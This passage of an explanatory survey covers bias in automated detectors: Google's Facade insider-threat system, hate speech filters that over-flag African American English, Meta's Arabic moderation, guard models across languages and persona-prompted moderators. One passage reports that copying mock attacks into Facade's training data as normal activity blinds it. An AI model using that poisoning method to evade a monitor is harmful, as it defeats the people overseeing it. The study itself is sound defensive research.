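If 1% of all accesses in a company are to payroll files, and payroll staff direct half of their accesses to these files, the lift for payroll staff is 50. If chip designers direct 0.01% of their accesses there, their lift is 0.01, and a chip designer who opens a payroll file gets a high score. A payroll team of three gets the same lift as a team of 300 with the same habits, because the team's size cancels out. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that the model does not unfairly highlight people for having an uncommon role.

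This improves on the one-average detector in the previous section, whose scores depended on group size. However, the proof assumes a perfectly trained model. With finite data, the model has few examples of rare roles and must generalize from more common ones, which could make its estimates worse for unusual employees. Someone whose job legitimately involves working across teams could also have a low lift for much of their ordinary work.

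A later filtering step also helps only employees who have similar colleagues. Facade discards a high-scoring event if enough people with similar co-workers opened similar resources at about the same time, on the assumption that they shared a business reason. For web requests, this cut the false positive rate more than 20-fold at the strictest thresholds.

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks posing as insiders, looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. If analysts had reviewed the ten highest-ranked of more than 100,000 employees each day, they would have caught three or four of the 15. The highest-ranked attack event was in the top 0.0003% of all events. Google accepts many misses to keep false alarms manageable, and relies on other defences to catch employees who steal files they normally work with.

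In one experiment, the researchers copied the mock attacks into Facade's training data and labelled them as ordinary activity. With up to four copies, Facade could still find some of the attacks when analysts audited one event in 100,000. With 256 copies or more, it did worse than selecting events at random. A detector treats misconduct as normal when it is common enough in the training logs, as expected from the first section's discussion of anomaly detectors in general.

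Kantchelian and colleagues say they check that "certain categories of employees" are not over-represented among the people Facade ends up flagging, but they do not name the categories or give figures. Because this check looks at how often employees are flagged, false positive rates could still differ between categories even if none were over-represented. They also say Facade does not apply to AI agents, which lack the meetings and managers it uses to describe people.

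### Bias in real insider threat programmes

*Strategies for Addressing Bias in Insider Threat Programs* (2022), published by the US trade association Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), covers the issue more broadly, arguing that bias can enter through the data an employer collects, the labels staff attach to it, the models and the investigators. Some of its claims are much better supported than others.

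| Claim | Evidence cited | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest records can bias employee profiles | Newspaper analysis of marijuana arrests in New York | Racial disparities in arrests, not in workplace alerts |
| Flagging travel to "countries of concern" picks out people with innocent family ties there | None | A plausible argument |
| The US government treated homosexuality as a security risk until 1995, although nobody had found a link with espionage | 1995 report by the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor | A written rule that people applied |
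| Investigators' assumptions can protect the real spy | Television report on the FBI's pursuit of CIA officer Brian Kelley while its own agent, Robert Hanssen, was the spy | One human investigation |
| An algorithm trained on data theft can miss physical theft | None | An illustration with an unnamed organisation |

None of this evidence compares how often insider threat detectors wrongly flag different groups. The travel example is still a concern. If a programme treats frequent trips to a particular country as a warning sign, it will flag people with relatives there more often for harmless reasons, even if its statistics are sound and its analysts are unprejudiced.

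INSA recommends hiding employees' identities until an analyst has made a first decision about an alert. This may reduce the analyst's bias, but it may not be enough, because Angdembay's swap experiment shows that a worker's profile can affect the score before the analyst sees anything. INSA also advises employers to combine computer logs with personnel, financial and behavioural records, so that no single source dominates. That could catch threats that the logs miss, but it would also give the detector more information about who each worker is.

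No published study appears to compare how often an automated insider threat detector flags, or wrongly flags, different groups of real employees. The closest evidence is about human security decisions. A 2021 US Senate report examined a security unit in the Commerce Department. The Hill's *Commerce office used racial profiling operating as ‘rogue’ police force* reports that the unit "broadly targeted" divisions with relatively high proportions of Asian-American employees. The Senate committee also found that the unit opened investigations without evidence of wrongdoing. Whistleblowers quoted in Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* said the unit habitually targeted people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent. This is serious evidence that officials treated real employees as suspects because of their background, but it includes no error rates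 and does not involve a trained detector.

The US Navy has looked for racial, ethnic and gender disparities in its personnel security programme. The outcomes studied include suspensions of access and security incident reports, according to OPA, the Defense Department's personnel research office. These outcomes result from the whole security process, so a disparity in them could not by itself show that a detector was at fault.

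The gap in the evidence is partly due to missing records. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) notes that the US clearance process collects no data on race, although agencies collect it separately during hiring. To compare false positive rates by race, an agency would have to link its alerts to those hiring records and then determine which flagged employees had done nothing wrong.

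## Hate speech filters, dialect and the people who label the data

Outsiders rarely see an employer's security alerts, but anyone can run public posts through a hate speech filter, so researchers know much more about whom these filters flag than about whom security alerts flag. Most filters are classifiers trained on posts that people have marked as toxic, the field's term for rude, abusive or hateful language. If labellers mistake one group's ordinary speech for abuse, the filter learns to make the same mistake.

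### Filters trained on tweets

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though many Black Americans don't use it and some of its speakers are not Black. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two popular collections of tweets used to train hate speech detectors. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

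Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that other researchers had built from some 60 million tweets with known locations. That model learned which words are common in areas where the census counted many Black or many white residents. It uses a tweet's wording to estimate how likely the tweet is to be AAE or "white-aligned" English.

The more a tweet looked like AAE, the more often labellers had called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one). Classifiers trained on these labels had much higher false positive rates for AAE. Among tweets in the smaller collection that labellers had not called offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the larger collection, the equivalent rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.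 The classifier for the smaller collection also passed 7.9% of the toxic tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

The first classifier was nonetheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Its accuracy and false positive rate on AAE tweets can both hold only if labellers had marked at least 87% of those tweets as offensive, since false positives can't exceed the 5.7% that the classifier got wrong. A classifier that used only dialect could label every AAE tweet in this collection offensive and be right at least 87% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore rewards a filter for treating dialect as a sign of offence, even in tweets that the labellers considered harmless.

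Both the labellers and the way the tweets were collected contributed to that 87%. The collection's creators searched Twitter for words from a hate speech lexicon. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that some of those words are common in AAE, so the search gathered a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, many of which contained words that labellers tend to mark.

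Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five collections, including the two above. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from people who mostly wrote in "black-aligned" language and 14.5 million from people who mostly wrote in "white-aligned" language.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Flag rate, black-aligned | Flag rate, white-aligned | Ratio |
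|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers, with one outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowdworkers (the smaller collection) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela (the larger collection) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The gap appears no matter who labelled the training data, including when activists did. However, nobody had labelled the millions of tweets the classifiers were tested on, so the table gives flag rates but doesn't show how many of the flags were mistakes.

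### What labellers know about the author

Sap and colleagues also tested whether people would judge the same tweets differently when prompted to think about the author's dialect or race. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers and collected five judgements per tweet from each group. One group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's inferred dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The figures below are for the AAE tweets.

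| What labellers saw | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and a prompt about race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every drop from the top row was statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. But a little context reduced the number of "could offend someone" judgments by roughly a quarter, so filters trained on the two sets of labels would learn different norms.

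### What labellers believe

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked at how labellers' beliefs affect their ratings. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. The participants also answered questions measuring seven attitudes. The table shows how each attitude, along with political leaning, correlated with the racism ratings.

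| Characteristic of the labeller | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality, resenting minorities) | −0.57 | +0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 | none found |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.47 | none found |
| Altruism | +0.44 | none found |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) |
| Empathy | +0.29 | none found |
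| Traditionalism | −0.24 | none found |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | none found |

Labellers' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they rated the anti-Black posts (0.57² ≈ 0.33), but less than 1% of the variation in how racist they rated the AAE posts. Nothing the researchers measured predicted how offensive labellers found the AAE posts, and white and Black labellers' ratings of those posts did not differ reliably. A platform could therefore recruit more Black labellers and still end up with a filter that penalises AAE.

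The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each post. This time, conservatives did rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But these posts could also contain swearing and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. Conservatives reacted especially strongly to one such slur. They had also found plain swearing more offensive in the first study, so they may have been reacting partly to vulgarity rather than dialect.

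A small case study compared these ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflected one group's views more than the other's. The next section covers more direct tests, which change a model's political leaning and measure its classifications.

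### Swearing, misjudged dialect or different content

The filters may react to swearing rather than dialect. To test this, Davidson and colleagues looked only at tweets containing a reclaimed form of the N-word, which was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on US crowdworkers' labels classed over 99% of these tweets as "hate" or "offensive", whichever group they came from. The results were similar for a common sexist insult. For these two words, then, the gap in flags comes almost entirely from how often each group uses them.

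The two words explain only part of the overall gap. This classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. The N-word variant appears in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the sexist insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if no tweet contained both words, they would account for about 3.3 points of the gap. Other swearwords must explain some of the rest, but Davidson and colleagues did not test them.

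Swearing also can't be neatly separated from dialect. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", but Sap, Card and their co-authors found that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. The swear word explains why the filter reacts to sentences like the first, but flagging them is still a mistake.

Inferring dialect from word frequencies could exaggerate the gap, because the words that make a tweet count as AAE may be the same ones that filters penalise. Sap and colleagues therefore ran their 2019 classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by Black participants an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. When tweets were grouped by inferred dialect instead, the figures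 were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap remains without the dialect model but is smaller, as one would expect when many Black users don't write in AAE all the time.

Real differences in content are harder to rule out. The 2019 comparisons of unlabelled tweets assume that people are no more abusive on average in one dialect than in another. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found two topics that were especially common among the tweets labelled abusive in the larger collection, one of them strongly associated with AAE. Either the speakers were abusive more often when discussing that topic or the labellers misread them, and the labels can't show which. The false positive rates don't settle it either, because a group with more recorded abuse tends to have a higher false positive rate at a common threshold, as the first section explained.

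One way around this is to express the same content in different dialects. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects. About half of the prompts were harmless. NSFW-T, a small open classifier that screens such prompts, flagged these shares of the harmless ones:

- Standard American English: 15.6%
- Chicano English: 43.8%
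- African American English: 32.4%
- Indian English: 15.7%
- Jamaican English: 8.0%

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was reacting to any unfamiliar spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a separate text model. Dialect raised flagging by up to 28 points more than the typos did. So unfamiliarity alone, which drives the anomaly scores in earlier sections, doesn't explain these flags.

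Rewriting text can change more than dialect, though. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a popular set of paired tweets because its instructions led translators to change word choice and formality too. The image prompts could have the same problem. In one published pair, "minimalist bedroom" became "plain lil' bedroom" and an unmade bed became one "all messed up". The experiment is good evidence that wording can trigger false flags when the scene is the same, but it can't fully separate the effect of dialect from that of slang.

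### Identity terms and hidden hate

A filter can also misclassify the name of a group as an attack on it. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man", because "gay" had often appeared as an insult in the comments it was trained on.

Commercial filters still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, in which people quote or echo hateful language to argue against it. All of them missed too much implicit hate. The paper gives the example of a statement that the amount of melanin in a person's skin determines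 their worth. This statement contains no slur and doesn't name a group.

Training data written by only a few people makes this worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones in the researcher-labelled collection listed first of the five above. A filter trained on that collection learns to recognise racism largely from one person's vocabulary.

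### Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms

The tests so far used research datasets or sent sample text to a filter. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) instead reviewed how the moderation system in use at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, performed during a crisis. In May 2021, as fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. Meta later hired BSR to investigate.

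BSR's 2022 review found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's automated tools also flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The lack of a Hebrew classifier made harmful Hebrew posts more likely to stay up, as did the loss of Hebrew-speaking moderators shortly before the crisis.

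BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. The dialect is less common than others, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand it. The reviewers' decisions became training data, so the classifiers would have learned any misreadings, as in the AAE studies.

Meta's written rules banned praise of organisations that the US government designates as terrorist, with no exception for an organisation's role in government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break this rule in ordinary political discussion and face steep penalties. Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

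BSR had access to internal data and individual cases, and concluded that the bias was unintentional. But nobody knew how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so BSR could not compare false positive rates between the two languages. It named the classifiers' lower accuracy in Palestinian Arabic as a likely cause for Meta to investigate, but reported no measurement of it.

Meta (2022) replied that it had launched a Hebrew classifier since the crisis. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including a system launched in November 2024 that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta expects fewer errors as a result but publishes no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much has changed. It has also dropped the idea of tracking how much hate speech targets each group. Two years after the review, the free-expression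 group ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little inflammatory Hebrew content.

### Whether newer filters have closed the gap

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2019 tests by running language-model moderators on real AAE tweets. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who also tested OpenAI's moderation service. It flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts in standard English, but it missed more of the harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, and the rate was 3.1 points lower in AAE and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English.

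There is more evidence on differences between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. Three were guard models, language models trained to screen text for safety. The test cases were implicit hate and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as counter-speech. The table shows English and the two languages the guard models handled worst.

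| Guard model | Language | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | English | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| | Arabic | 43.4% | 49.7% | 0.55 |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 22.7% | 72.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
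| | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

In the other nine languages, English among them, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for each of the larger two. Arabic and Hindi hardly improved, so the gap between languages was wider in the larger models. Native speakers could judge most of the cases correctly, averaging 86% accuracy across the harmful and harmless Arabic cases and 92% across the Hindi ones. The models flag so little Hindi of any kind that an auditor who checked only false positives would conclude that they treat Hindi speakers best.

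These error rates would not apply to ordinary posts, because the harmless cases were chosen to be difficult. The guard models are also meant mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that sells moderation technology based on the approach they favour, though they did not test its products.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ran 669,280 requests for misinformation through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. The first two usually flagged under 10% of the requests. The third still flagged under 10% in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often flagged 30 to 50% in other languages. The upgrade improved detection for most users, but it also created a gap between Igbo and other languages that had barely existed before.

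When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter of the NSFW-T type on the same total number of prompts, with equal shares from standard English and the five dialects, the dialect gap disappeared. Each dialect prompt kept the label of its standard English original, so no labeller had to judge the dialect. A platform that collects real posts would need people to label them, which could reintroduce the labellers' bias.

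## Hate speech detectors given a political outlook

The beliefs of the people who label posts affect what a detector learns, but those labels alone can't show how much a political outlook would change the detector. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving copies of one language model different political leanings and the same classification task. Some train the model further on partisan text, while others only prompt it to answer as a particular person.

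Here, a model's "political outlook" means only that its answers to political questions lean one way. Most of these studies measure this lean with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The answers give two scores from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

### Training on partisan text

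In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether partisan writing that is not openly hateful could still skew a hate speech detector. They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. They made four new versions by continuing this training, each on one of four collections of about the same size: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. To avoid creating hateful models, they used a hate speech classifier to remove any text that might be hateful.

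They then checked each version's outlook by having it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree". Training on the left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four new versions to detect hate speech, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for that one task. All five got the same 76,736 labelled texts and the same settings. The researchers made five misinformation detectors in the same way, using fact-checked claims. Within each set of five, the detectors differed only in the partisan text used in the earlier training.

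| Further training | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Misinformation, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.74% | 88.80% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75% | 88.61% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78% | 87.84% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45% | 86.51% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34% | 86.01% |

The hate speech scores span less than half a percentage point. The right-leaning versions did lose two to three points on misinformation.

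Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for harmful and one for harmless texts. With m as the miss rate and f as the false positive rate:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − m) + (1 − f)] / 2

Two detectors can have the same score and affect users very differently. A detector that misses 5% of hate and wrongly flags 15% of harmless texts scores 90%, and so does one that misses 15% of hate and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts.

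### Who the hate is aimed at

The versions differ more when the results are split by the group that the hate targets. These figures are ordinary accuracy.

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Muslims | 90.0% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Jews | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
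| Asian people | 91.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| Latino people | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Women | 86.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Christians | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Men | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| White people | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Most of the table fits this conclusion. Both left-leaning models beat both right-leaning models for six of the ten groups, and the reverse is true for white people.

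The results for men don't fit the pattern. The model trained on right-leaning news did best on hate aimed at men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst. The 3.2-point gap between them is the largest in the table, though the two models are supposed to share an outlook. News and Reddit differ in vocabulary, tone and subject as well as politics, and any of these could affect a detector. There are no margins of error for the individual groups, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

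The left-leaning detectors were more accurate on hate against minorities, but they mostly didn't catch more of it. An appendix gives the share of hateful texts that each detector caught and its precision, the share of its flags that were right. The false positive rate can be calculated from these two figures and the accuracy.

Take the right-leaning Reddit version and the texts grouped under Black targets. The three published figures fit together only if about 302 in every 1,000 of these texts are hateful. The detector caught 87.4% of them, or 264. Since 76.4% of its flags were right, it must have raised about 346 flags in all, 82 of them on the 698 harmless texts. That is a false positive rate of 11.7%. The same calculation for other groups gives these results:

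| Target | Missed, left Reddit | Missed, right Reddit | Wrongly flagged, left Reddit | Wrongly flagged, right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 13.0% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Muslims | 13.5% | 10.6% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Jews | 15.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Women | 21.6% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Christians | 25.9% | 20.6% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Men | 26.1% | 28.5% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| White people | 24.1% | 27.0% | 10.8% | 7.0% |

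For most target groups, the right-leaning Reddit version missed less hate than the left-leaning one but was less accurate because it raised more false alarms. For white targets, it missed more hate and raised fewer false alarms. So the further training changed how readily the detector flagged texts, and the change depended on the target group.

The dataset groups texts by target and does not record who wrote them, so these false positive rates don't show whose posts the detectors wrongly flag. A text also counts as harmless only because somebody labelled it that way, and such labels have the problems that the dialect studies found.

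For misinformation, Feng and colleagues report that versions were stricter with outlets of the opposite political leaning. In their examples, the left-leaning versions caught a false claim by Donald Trump about crime but accepted one by Bernie Sanders about water prices, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. The evidence for particular outlets is weak because it seems to rest on few items. Precision on *National Review* items was 90.0% for three versions and 81.8% for the fourth, which is what nine right out of ten and nine out of eleven would give.

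### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Giving a model a persona takes only a few lines in the prompt and avoids the time and computing power needed for retraining. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, using short descriptions from a public collection. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme scores, 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model classify the same texts or memes while playing each persona. They also made a second selection of 200 personas from the far economic left and 200 from the far right.

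The texts were 10,000 items from the hate speech dataset that Feng and colleagues used. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. The false positive rates are calculated from the published flag rates, precision and miss rates.

| Personas | Flag rate | Miss rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.7% | 78.9% |
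| Authoritarian left | 34.7% | 20.8% | 22.3% | 78.1% |
| Libertarian right | 35.2% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 78.2% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 16.5% | 23.7% | 77.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes because the extra correct flags largely offset the extra wrong ones. Switching from authoritarian-right to libertarian-left personas made Llama flag about 520 more of the 10,000 texts, roughly 207 correctly and 313 wrongly, so accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A platform that checked only accuracy would see almost no difference between the personas, even though the share of hate speech Llama missed had fallen by more than a third.

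All three text models flagged the most content under libertarian-left personas, but the order of the other personas varied. Qwen2.5-32B flagged the least under authoritarian-left personas (28.2%), slightly less than under authoritarian-right ones (29.1%). Among the models that read memes, the smaller Qwen model flagged the most under libertarian-right personas. Left-wing personas therefore did not consistently lead to more flags than right-wing ones.

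### Attacks on the left and on the right

A general hate speech dataset contains little that divides people by party, so Civelli and colleagues also tested the personas from the two economic extremes on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. People had labelled all of these posts hateful.

They used odds ratios to compare the results. The odds of a flag are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of attacks on liberals under left-wing personas, giving odds of 0.696/0.304 = 2.29, and 51.0% under right-wing ones, giving odds of 1.04. The odds ratio is 2.29/1.04, or about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means the model flagged more under left-wing personas than under right-wing ones, and a ratio below 1 means it flagged less.

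| Target of the attack | Llama 70B, left personas | Llama 70B, right personas | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
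| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

In the two larger models, left-wing personas made the model more likely to flag attacks on the left and less likely to flag attacks on the right, and right-wing personas did the reverse. The small Llama model flagged more content under left-wing personas, whoever the target was. Model size could explain this difference, but the three models come from two families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of family.

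Llama-3.1-70B flagged an average of 62.8% of the posts under left-wing personas and 50.5% under right-wing ones. This gap depends on how many posts attacked each side, so it doesn't show that the right-wing personas were more tolerant of political abuse in general. Their average is so close to their rates for attacks on the left that fewer than half of the posts can have targeted the right. A collection with more attacks on conservatives would narrow or reverse the gap.

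Every post in this test was hateful, so the results don't measure false positives. A left-wing persona might make the model better at recognising abuse of liberals, or just more likely to flag any harsh criticism of them. The researchers would have needed to include harmless criticism of each side as well to tell these apart.

### How large is the persona effect?

An earlier study by three of the same researchers had found almost no effect. Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, gave one image-reading model, IDEFICS-3, 60 personas from the four corners of the political compass and 1,000 memes from each of two datasets. They measured agreement between pairs of personas with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the first dataset, average kappa was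 0.863 for personas from the same corner and 0.851 for personas from different corners. On the second, the figures were 0.817 and 0.806.

They then took 40 personas from the economic extremes and added an explicit left-wing or right-wing label to each. Agreement on the first dataset still barely depended on politics. On the second, the two sides diverged slightly, with a kappa of 0.859 among right-wing personas, 0.849 among left-wing ones and 0.807 between the two groups.

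The two studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because the earlier one tested a small model on material where politics made little difference. The later one also tested IDEFICS-3 on memes, with many more personas, and found kappas of 0.863 within corners and 0.843 between them. The gap was still small, but now statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B showed a wider gap on the general hate speech texts (0.878 and 0.840) and a much wider one on the attacks on political groups (0.583 and 0.414).

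A model's labels under two personas can also agree closely when one persona consistently leads it to flag more texts. Suppose one persona leads the model to flag 31.5% of texts, and another leads it to flag all of those and a further 5.2% of texts. The labels match on 94.8% of texts and kappa is about 0.88, but every mismatch is a text flagged only under the second persona.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They ran each model with five political personas and with none on 13,320 texts from the same hate speech dataset, half of them hateful. For each condition, they drew 300 combinations of instructions, context and persona wording. The choice of persona changed the average probability of "hate" that the models gave, but usually by no more than the wording of the instructions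 did. Debevc and colleagues call the effect modest compared with those of model size and target group. With no persona, average AUROC was 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for hate against women.

Their main measure would not show the pattern in the political attacks, though, because it averages the probability of "hate" over all ten target groups. A persona that raised the probability for some targets and lowered it for others could appear to have no effect. A change in average probability also can't be compared directly with a difference in AUROC, because the two are on different scales.

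The same study gives reasons to distrust political labels on models. Someone who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 4.4 points towards authoritarian on the Political Compass Test, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look authoritarian even if it ignored the statements. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options to cancel this out. They also found that models often failed to play the authoritarian-left persona. Across all but the smallest model, an average of 74% of the economic answers leaned left as instructed, but only 48% of the social answers leaned authoritarian, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A test of "authoritarian-left moderation" may therefore not measure the effect of that outlook unless the researchers select personas by their actual answers, as Civelli and colleagues did.

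Simulated partisans may not behave like real ones either. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of US election posts, human labellers further to the right were slightly *more* likely to call a post hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14). The direction of this correlation may depend on the posts, since conservatives in the labelling studies described earlier rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did.

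A persona can make a model more accurate without having the better outlook. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), a right-wing persona matched human labels much better than a left-wing one in two models, Mistral and GPT-OSS. The models also tended to rate posts as more hateful than the human labellers did. If the right-wing persona made them flag fewer posts, as it often did in the tests by Civelli and colleagues, it would have corrected some of this excess. The same persona could make a model that flagged too few posts less accurate.

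### Training compared with prompting

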